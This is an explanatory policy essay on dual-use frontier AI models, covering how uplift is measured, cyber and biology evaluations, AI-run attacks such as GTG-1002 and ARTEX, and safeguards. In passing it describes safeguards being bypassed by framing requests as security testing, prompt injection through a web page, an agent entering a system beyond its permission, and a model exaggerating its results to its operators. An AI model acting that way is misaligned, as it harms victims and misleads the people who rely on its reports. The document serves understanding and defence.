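# Dual-use capabilities of frontier AI models and the case for government engagement with their developers

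## What dual-use means for frontier AI models

A dual-use capability is one that serves legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause serious harm. Officials have long applied the term to exports such as lasers and sensors, to encryption software, and to research on dangerous pathogens. They now also apply it to frontier models, the general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix them or help a criminal break in. A model with a good command of virology could help a vaccine maker or someone who wants a weapon.

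Private companies train most frontier models and decide when to release them, while governments are responsible for public safety and hold classified knowledge about weapons and hostile hackers. Policymakers in Washington, London and Brussels are now debating how companies and governments should deal with each other over misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Much of the vocabulary of that debate, and some of its confusion, comes from older dual-use technologies.

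### Pathogens and encryption

The oldest definitions of "dual-use" come from export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), describes a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction (*“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*). The European Union defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses (EUR-Lex, *dual use export controls*). The American wording suits AI rather better, since much of the worry about AI concerns criminals and terrorists as well as armies.

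In biology, "dual use" often describes knowledge. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)'s *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) defined dual-use research as legitimate research whose results could also be deliberately used for harm. Taken literally, that covers a great deal of biology, so OSTP defined a narrower subset, "dual use research of concern", whose results could be directly misapplied to threaten public health, agriculture or national security on a broad scale. To make this subset workable, OSTP limited oversight to experiments that used one of 15 named agents and toxins and also fell into one of seven categories of effect. One commenter had proposed dropping the list of agents and reviewing any experiment with one of the seven effects, and two had wanted to include experiments run entirely on computers. OSTP kept the narrow scope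 because reviewing dual use research of concern would be new to many institutions.

In July 2026 OSTP approved a policy that bars federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and replaces the 2024 dual-use research rules, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR). Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. OSTP will also convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between biology and AI, but the policy does not outright ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

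Encryption raised a different difficulty because the same mathematics protects a bank's records and a smuggler's messages, and nobody has found a strong cipher that works only for honest people. In a memorandum of November 1996, the White House (1996) warned that international criminal organizations could use encryption products to threaten the safety of Americans, but also acknowledged that the products had widespread legitimate uses in protecting privacy. In the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), President Clinton called them "dual-use encryption products". The phrase had legal consequences. Under a rule in the Federal Register (1996), the Commerce Department took over certain encryption items that had previously been listed with weapons on the US Munitions List. Officials still wanted to control these items, but no longer treated them as weapons.

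### The 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model

President Biden carried the term over to AI in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its construction. The developer, which is the organization that trains a model and decides on its release, must have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels). The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output, and it must be applicable in a wide range of contexts. The rest of the definition concerned ability. The model must perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety. The order named three kinds of risk:

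- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across many targets
- evading human control or oversight by deception or concealment.

The weapons and cyberattack clauses describe people misusing a model, but the clause on human control describes a model escaping its operators, which could happen without anyone acting maliciously.

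A model also met the definition regardless of its safeguards, the measures that make misuse harder, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. This was sensible, because if the definition had exempted models with safeguards, a developer could have avoided it by adding one that a clever user could bypass. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers from the US standards institute, warns that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords them or adds text.

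The size condition was weaker. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, pointed out that AI researchers use "foundation model" without a size threshold, and that not all foundation models have dual-use capabilities. NIST added that many smaller, specialized models can also be used to cause harm, and that it is unclear how size, training data and computing power relate to what a model can do.

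The definition lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The later federal category is narrower. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, a "covered frontier model" qualifies by its cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the test does not cover biological or chemical weapons.

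### Why a general-purpose model differs from a dual-use component

The Congressional Research Service compares the new category of dual-use AI models with the sensors, lasers and avionics that fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Both categories are meant to give governments an early look at something risky, but the models themselves fit the comparison less well.

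A frontier AI model has no separate part for attack that its developer could leave out of a civilian version, because the same understanding of code is needed to write a program, find its flaws, repair it or break into it. An export official dealing with a laser, by contrast, can describe it by its power and wavelength, name the buyer on the license and refuse the sale.

Suppose someone gives a model several hundred lines from a program that handles file uploads and asks it to find any flaw that would let an outsider run commands on the server, explain the flaw, and write a short test file that proves it. A security engineer at a hospital that runs the program might send this request. She needs the proof because a suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless, and she needs it again to check that the vendor's repair works. A member of a ransomware gang, which locks up organizations' data and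 demands payment, might send exactly the same words after noticing that the hospital runs the program. An answer that helps her would also help him. They differ in whether they have permission to test the server and in what they do with the file afterwards, but the request contains neither fact.

The engineer and the gang member could each add that they work for the hospital. A developer may learn more from the account's history, or from the next request if it asks how to hide the traces of a break-in, but a careful attacker will use another account or another model for such questions. Blocking every request of this kind turns away people who repair software, while answering them all helps attackers as well as defenders. Much of the work on safeguards involves looking for evidence outside the request, including who the user is.

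Legitimate and harmful uses overlap more in some fields than in others. Hardly anyone outside a few specialist laboratories needs help making a virus spread more easily, so a developer that refuses such requests inconveniences few people. But many security professionals look for flaws in code every day. A rule that hinders little legitimate work in biology may therefore hinder a good deal of it in cybersecurity, which is one reason to be suspicious of general arguments about "dual-use AI".

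Frontier models also differ from controlled lasers in scale. A supplier sends a laser to one customer at a time, but when a developer opens a popular model to the public, millions of people can have the same capability on the same day, along with any weakness in its safeguards that one of them discovers and passes on. The developer also can't be sure in advance what the model can do, whereas laser makers mostly know what a laser does before they ship it. *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments under the Executive Order* (Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung, 2024) names three problems in governing these models: dangerous abilities may be unexpected and hard to detect, developers cannot reliably control a widely deployed model, and models may spread quickly, so that people get around the safeguards.

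A model can be dual-use without being a weapon. NIST notes that causing serious harm usually takes a series of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Others may require laboratories, materials or a means of delivery. An attacker may also already have a better tool. NIST's guidance therefore covers only the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. A related measure, uplift, is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with a model compared with the best tools available without it. Current uplift has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from the definition of dual-use.

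### Who controls the model

Several organizations may stand between the training of a model and the person who uses it. For example, a small company might sell a code-checking tool built on a model that another company, the developer, trained. The small company is the deployer, the organization that offers a model, or a product built on it, to users. It writes the model's standing instructions, decides who can open an account, and sees what its customers do, while those customers see only the tool. A third business, the inference provider, may own the computers that run the model. Often the developer fills this role itself, and sometimes a cloud company does so under contract.

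The options for dealing with misuse depend above all on who has access to a model's weights (its trained parameters). The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on machines that it or its contractors control, and everyone else sends requests to those machines. If the developer instead publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy.

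| Point of control | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer sets them and can revise them | The developer sets them at release; anyone with a copy can then try to train them away |
| Access | The developer chooses deployers and direct users; deployers choose their customers | Anyone can download a copy; each hosting service chooses only its own customers |
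| Filters and usage logs | The developer, deployer or inference provider can run them | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to have any |
| Withdrawal after a problem | The developer can cut off access | The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot recall copies |

Developers control closed weights only while the weights stay closed. A thief who copies them gets everything in the right-hand column, which is why NIST asks cloud companies to protect weights in proportion to the risk. NIST directs most of its advice to initial developers, since they know most about a model's design and can reduce its risks early. It also recommends actions for deployers, platforms that host models and outside evaluators. With open weights, the period before publication matters far more than anything that follows, because a later agreement with the developer doesn't bind other people who already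 have a copy.

### Misuse and unauthorized action by an agent

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. If a person tells an agent to break into a company's network and it does, that is misuse. If an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow database and the agent, unasked, finds a stray password and uses it to enter a system the engineer had no right to open, that is unauthorized action. The damage might be the same in both cases, but in the second nobody intended it.

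The two problems need different remedies. Identity checks and refusals can stop a malicious customer, but they wouldn't help in the engineer's case, because she would pass any identity check and her request was harmless. Protection there has to come from limiting what the agent can access and having someone monitor what it does. Some incidents are harder to classify. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page, and an agent reads the page and sends its user's files to the criminal, that counts as misuse because a person meant harm, even though that person was not the user.

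Policy has not always separated deliberate misuse from unintended harm. The White House put weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control into one definition in 2023, whereas NIST limited its draft to deliberate misuse. There is some reason to consider the two together, since an agent that can break into a server unasked could presumably do it on request. But an agent's unauthorized break-in is evidence only of what the model can do, not that criminals have obtained the model, got past its safeguards or gained anything over the tools they already had.

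### From information exchange to binding rules

Four public bodies matter most in dealings between governments and developers:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department and formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government.
- The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, leads the classified benchmarking of models under Executive Order 14409.
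- The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models.

Engagement means any sustained dealings between a government and developers over misuse risk. In the lightest form, they exchange information. A developer might tell an agency about an attack it has noticed on its service, or an agency might warn developers about a group of hackers. Governments can also publish advice that developers need not follow, as NIST did in its draft guide.

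Voluntary testing requires more of developers, because they have to provide access to a model. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements under which NIST was to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the results. Executive Order 14409 also relies on developers' consent and does not require them to get a license.

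Engagement becomes regulation, properly speaking, only beyond this point, where a developer that declines to take part breaks the law. A legislature can require developers to disclose their safety practices, report incidents or submit to audits. It can also make testing a condition of release, or let an official block a release or order a model off the market. A person can consistently want more engagement and no new regulation. Another can hold that voluntary testing will fail when it matters, because the developer with the most to hide can decline it. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers among the possible gaps in the 2026 order, and asks Congress to consider whether to rely on voluntary engagement or require testing before release.

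In practice, the line between voluntary and mandatory government involvement is less clear than the definitions suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration that made its review voluntary also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer considering a voluntary request from such a government will know that the government can also impose requirements.

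## How much current models help attackers

Uplift can be measured as an attacker's success rate with the model (p₁) minus the same attacker's success rate without it (p₀). Marginal risk is the expected extra harm from that uplift, so it also depends on how many people attack and how much damage each successful attack does.

Most published tests of frontier models don't measure this difference. A tester gives a model a task, such as answering questions about virology or breaking into a practice network, and records how often it succeeds. The test usually includes no human attacker and no comparison with what an attacker could do without the model. The scores are still informative, particularly in cybersecurity, where a model may carry out much of an attack itself, but estimating uplift from them requires further argument.

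### High scores and small differences

A model can score well on a test of expert knowledge and still provide little uplift. Suppose, for example, that a model correctly answers 90 percent of a set of expert questions about growing viruses. A hundred untrained people try to grow a harmless virus with only a search engine to help them, and five succeed. Another hundred have both the search engine and the model, and six succeed, so the model's uplift is one percentage point. Most of the failures came from contamination and clumsy handling, which the model could do little about.

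A difference that small can still do a lot of damage if enough attackers get it, as a few more invented cases show:

| Attackers | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled intruders who already have good tools | 100 | 80% | 82% | 2 |
| Fraudsters sending deceptive messages | 100,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 200 |
| Small groups attempting a biological weapon | 50 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05 |

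Fraudsters' chance of success rises by only a fifth of a percentage point per attempt, yet they account for nearly all the extra crimes. For biological weapons, the increase works out at one extra success in twenty years, but that success might kill many people.

The table assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, which is probably its least realistic assumption. If an intruder who used to try ten networks a month can now try a hundred, with the same 3 percent chance of breaking into each, his uplift per attempt is zero, but his expected break-ins rise from 0.3 a month to 3.

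How much a model appears to help attackers also depends on the baseline, because the best tools available without it include other models. Once attackers can download an open-weight model that does the same job, a new closed model adds little, even if AI as a whole helps them a great deal. Open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks, though UK AISI finds that the gap has narrowed since 2025. If ten successive models each added two points over the last, each would look fairly harmless, but together they would add twenty. A developer's report that its new model adds little is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model was compared with.

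### Simulated attacks on company networks

UK AISI's simpler public tests of cyber ability are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

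Exercises like these test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

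UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be luck, but the newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came within weeks of Mythos Preview, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's first published result as 2 of 10 and noted that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

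UK AISI has also tried to measure the rate of progress. It estimates how long each of its shorter, self-contained tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. This length, called the time horizon, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

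These doubling times are approximate. For most tasks, UK AISI relied on experts' estimates of duration rather than timing people, and only six tasks last eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite can't measure the upper limit of its ability. The institute also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and models do better with more. Still, the pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. It seems safe to conclude that the horizon has doubled in months rather than years, but not that it will continue to do so.

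Developers may not be able to avoid this progress by leaving hacking out of a model's training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI sees cyberattack ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI made this classification itself, but UK AISI published a relevant result three months later.

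Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building a harder simulation, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. The models were given only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one more run cut short by an unrelated fault.

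The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At these prices, computing costs would deter hardly anyone with access to such a model.

Some of the conditions favored the models. The testers used versions with the cyber safeguards disabled, so the public could not expect the same results from the released product. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the company's outer machines. UK AISI had switched off one of Windows' own protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the simulated company used no cloud services, which is unusual today. On the other hand, a human guiding the model, a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the results.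 UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Zero Energy is good evidence about p₁ in a restricted setting, but it provides no estimate of p₀.

### Attacks on real organizations

In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of a large real attack run mostly by AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each campaign. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as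 legitimate security testing.

Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check its claims, which reduced the time they saved.

Outsiders could confirm little of this. Anthropic named no victims and did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security firms use to look for the same intruders. Its estimate of the model's share of the work came from logs that only it held. The account was plausible, and became more so once UK AISI had watched models carry out long attacks unaided. But the model's share of the work does not measure how much it added to what the attackers could do. A well-resourced state group can break into companies without AI. The model probably saved the group labor and might have let it attack more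 organizations at once, but Anthropic's figures do not show how many the group would have breached otherwise.

On November 13, 2026, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an alert about ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to other companies' models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers had used it since at least August against banks, hospitals, manufacturers and government bodies, and in some cases had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. The FBI judged that the tool lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and lets small groups run several campaigns at once.

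The damage is harder to establish. Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. News outlets also repeated a claim that attackers reached more than 2,250 organizations through a compromised backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that this figure counts attempted sign-ins, and that the FBI named no hospital or government department as a confirmed victim.

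Amazon, which sells cloud computing and access to AI models, reported on the same day that its decoy systems had recorded ARTEX agents at work in October and early November. In the most prominent campaign, the attackers stole credentials for commercial AI models and used them to pay for searches for more credentials, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Amazon could not verify the agents' claims of success on systems outside its view. That caution seems right, given how Claude exaggerated to its operators in 2025. The Vanguard USA also cites a report by the security firm CrowdStrike that one Chinese group had used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

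The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap "Flash" models, because they balanced ability and cost and rarely refused requests framed as security testing. Other models scored higher, so many attackers evidently need only a model that is good enough, cheap and compliant. Tests of the most capable closed models may therefore be a poor guide to current attacks, and may be more useful for forecasting what cheap models will do later.

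None of this evidence has a comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the ARTEX victims would have suffered a break-in anyway. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, but these totals do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. In large organizations, 88 percent of incidents began by one of four routes, including deceptive emails and the misuse of valid accounts, which attackers used long before they had AI.

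The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a November speech that he expected attackers to find and exploit old, tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale. Any coming rise in incidents would not be "because AI has invented new ways to attack us", he argued in the speech, which was quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He was predicting a rise in the number of attempts more than in their success rate. The NCSC also thinks it highly likely that ransomware with AI-powered components will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

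### The cryptography results of late 2026

Models have also begun to contribute new research on breaking cryptography. For a few days this looked like the most alarming development of the year, because cryptography protects almost everything else on a network, and anyone who knew of a practical attack could use it everywhere at once.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based cryptography, a family of methods that protect data with mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. Governments and companies are adopting these methods in case future quantum computers break older ones such as RSA. With the help of unreleased Claude models, Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) describes. The algorithm is asymptotically faster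 than known methods, meaning that it is faster on large enough problems, but at the sizes used in practice it is far slower than known attacks.

Outside researchers agreed with this assessment. A panel of 21 cryptographers calculated that breaking today's encryption in this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes reviewers as saying that the necessary computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains, though one of them still found the result theoretically surprising. Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in these standards over the long run, and the panel thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack. In July,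 Anthropic had also reported improved attacks on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA and two other US security bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The White House repeated the assessment on December 3, after a meeting with AI companies, the broadcaster CNA reported. The White House referred only to recent discoveries by AI companies, without naming any. Anthropic's lattice results were the obvious subject, since the company had published them that week and shared drafts with the government, but the wording could also cover other findings.

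In its own advisory, issued alongside the joint statement and quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and that these, together with quantum computing, posed a significant threat. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance of no practical consequences, unless the NSA was referring to the long term or to unpublished discoveries.

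Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam gave ITPro a partial explanation. The joint statement concerned whether anyone can break well-implemented encryption now, while the NSA was worried about adversaries who collect encrypted data today to read it years later. The agency's news release also mentions this practice, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A hospital's records might need to stay secret for fifty years, so an attack that becomes possible in twenty could still expose them.

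The published results do not help attackers working now. They do show that a model can help find an attack that experts did not know about, which is different from repeating known techniques faster. Anthropic was looking for weaknesses so that others could fix them, and the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that such attempts are the only way to build trust in cryptography. But the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had let fear about deployed systems spread for days before it published anything.

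### Biology and chemistry

Biology is the only field with a large trial that directly compares success rates with and without AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. Both groups received training only in safety.

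Participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

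The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also finished the task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

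A ratio of 1.42 means little without the baseline success rate. If 5 percent of novices would complete a task without a model's help, 1.42 times as many is about 7 percent, an uplift of two percentage points. If 50 percent would, 1.42 times as many is 71 percent, an uplift of 21 points.

Hong and colleagues did not show that models are useless to novices. When planning the trial, they assumed that 18.8 percent of people without models and 40.4 percent of those with them would finish the core tasks. So few did in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial does provide a rough ceiling, since an average effect much above 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely for similar people using similar models.

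The models in the trial date from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived only partway through, and the leading models of late 2026 are more than a year newer. The participants were also beginners with AI as well as with laboratories. They had four hours of training in using models, and 40 percent never uploaded an image to ask what they were looking at. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice could not easily notice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

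Anthropic has come to a more worrying view of its own later models. Its frontier safety framework sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 covers weapons of a known kind. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 covers novel weapons, with the potential for harm far beyond past catastrophes. The users in question are stronger too, such as a team with expert backing and some resources.

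In 2026 Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. In its June system card (a developer's technical report on a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors, but still judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

The trial and the CB-1 finding do not necessarily conflict, although the first shows little benefit to novices and the second implies a significant one. They concern models about a year apart and address different questions. Hong and colleagues measured what a sample of ordinary beginners achieved on average. Anthropic was deciding which safeguards to require, so it makes sense to act before there is proof and to worry more about an unusually determined user than the average one. Both thresholds also describe what a model could do with its safeguards removed, not what a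 customer can get from it. Still, "significantly help" is a matter of judgment, and no outside group has published a trial of comparable size with 2026 models that would test it. The evidence on chemistry is even thinner, as Hong and colleagues' tasks included no chemical synthesis.

### What sceptics dispute

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had people watching the network, so sceptics can fairly object that a competent security team would notice an agent making thousands of attempts and cut it off. The NCSC accepts much of this. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said Zero Energy did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many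 real ones. The FBI found that ARTEX makes a lot of noise but often moves too fast for defenders to coordinate a response. The lack of defenders in the tests is therefore a good reason to doubt that current models could defeat a well-run bank, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they could defeat a small firm with nobody on duty at night.

A second complaint is that developers assess their own models. OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, and Anthropic decided where its models stand on CB-1 and CB-2 and how much of the GTG-1002 campaign Claude had carried out. A company might exaggerate a danger to attract attention or sell defensive tools, or understate it to avoid costly safeguards. The complaint is now weaker in cybersecurity because UK AISI, the FBI and Amazon have each produced their own evidence, although UK AISI relies on developers for access to unreleased models and versions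 without safeguards. It still stands in biology, where the large independent trial is out of date and the newer judgments are the developer's own.

Independent experts' predictions have also been unreliable. UK AISI underestimated models when it expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved through 2026. In biology, the specialists and experienced forecasters whom Hong and colleagues surveyed overestimated them. They expected 27 percent of novices with models to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share, and expected models to more than double the success rate.

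Those two errors fit the sceptics' best argument, that knowledge is not the main obstacle to causing serious harm. This is often true in a laboratory. Novices in the trial were given equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and most still failed at work that takes practiced manual skill, which a model can explain but cannot yet perform. On a computer network, though, an agent can run commands itself, see the results and try something else, so that obstacle is largely absent. The attacker still has to get in and avoid detection, but needs much less skill of their own.

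## What developers and deployers can do to prevent misuse

An attacker who relies on a model for skill also depends on whoever runs it, so the developer has several chances to intervene. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers, close suspicious accounts, check users' identities, and release the riskiest capabilities to a few trusted people first. It also has to protect the model's weights from theft, because most of these measures stop working on a stolen copy.

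The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, reports that its members usually combine several safeguards because no single one is reliable. The Forum is fairly frank about where each safeguard fails.

### Training data and trained refusals

The earliest safeguard is to remove hazardous documents from the training data, using keyword searches or models that recognize material such as detailed methods for making weapons. If this works, even a clever request can't draw out dangerous knowledge, because the model doesn't have it. Filtering is most promising where the hazardous literature is small and few people need it, as in some parts of virology.

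Filtering training data can also make the model worse at legitimate work. The Frontier Model Forum points out that data about pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines, and that removing all dual-use data would severely degrade models for science, medicine and security. Even a filtered model may infer something dangerous from documents that each look harmless, and a user who already has the missing knowledge can supply it. In cybersecurity, filtering is barely an option, because hacking ability comes with programming ability.

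Researchers have tried removing specific knowledge after training instead, a method called unlearning. The Forum warns that a modest amount of further training may restore that knowledge.

Developers rely more on refusals. After the main training, they show the model examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them. Refusals cost almost nothing per request and carry over into every product deployers build on the model. They stop people who ask plainly and give up when the model refuses, who are probably most of those who ask.

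Refusal training changes how a model responds without removing the underlying ability, so determined users keep finding requests that get around it. Newer models resist these requests better. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused about nine in ten prohibited cyber requests written to get around its training, compared with about six in ten for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a failure rate of about one in ten is still high if an attacker can keep trying.

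Refusals also hinder legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals have met high refusal rates across frontier models. A hospital engineer who needs proof that a flaw is real may get the same refusal as a ransomware gang.

### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a separate model that reads a request, an answer or both, and estimates whether they concern something forbidden. It can stop an answer that the main model would otherwise give, and a developer can update it without retraining the main model. The developer can send doubtful cases to a slower, more careful check or to a human reviewer instead of blocking them outright.

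The main difficulty is that nearly all requests are legitimate. If a service receives ten million requests a day and 100 of them are attempts at serious misuse, a classifier that catches 90 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags only 1 percent of other requests would block 90 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones each day.

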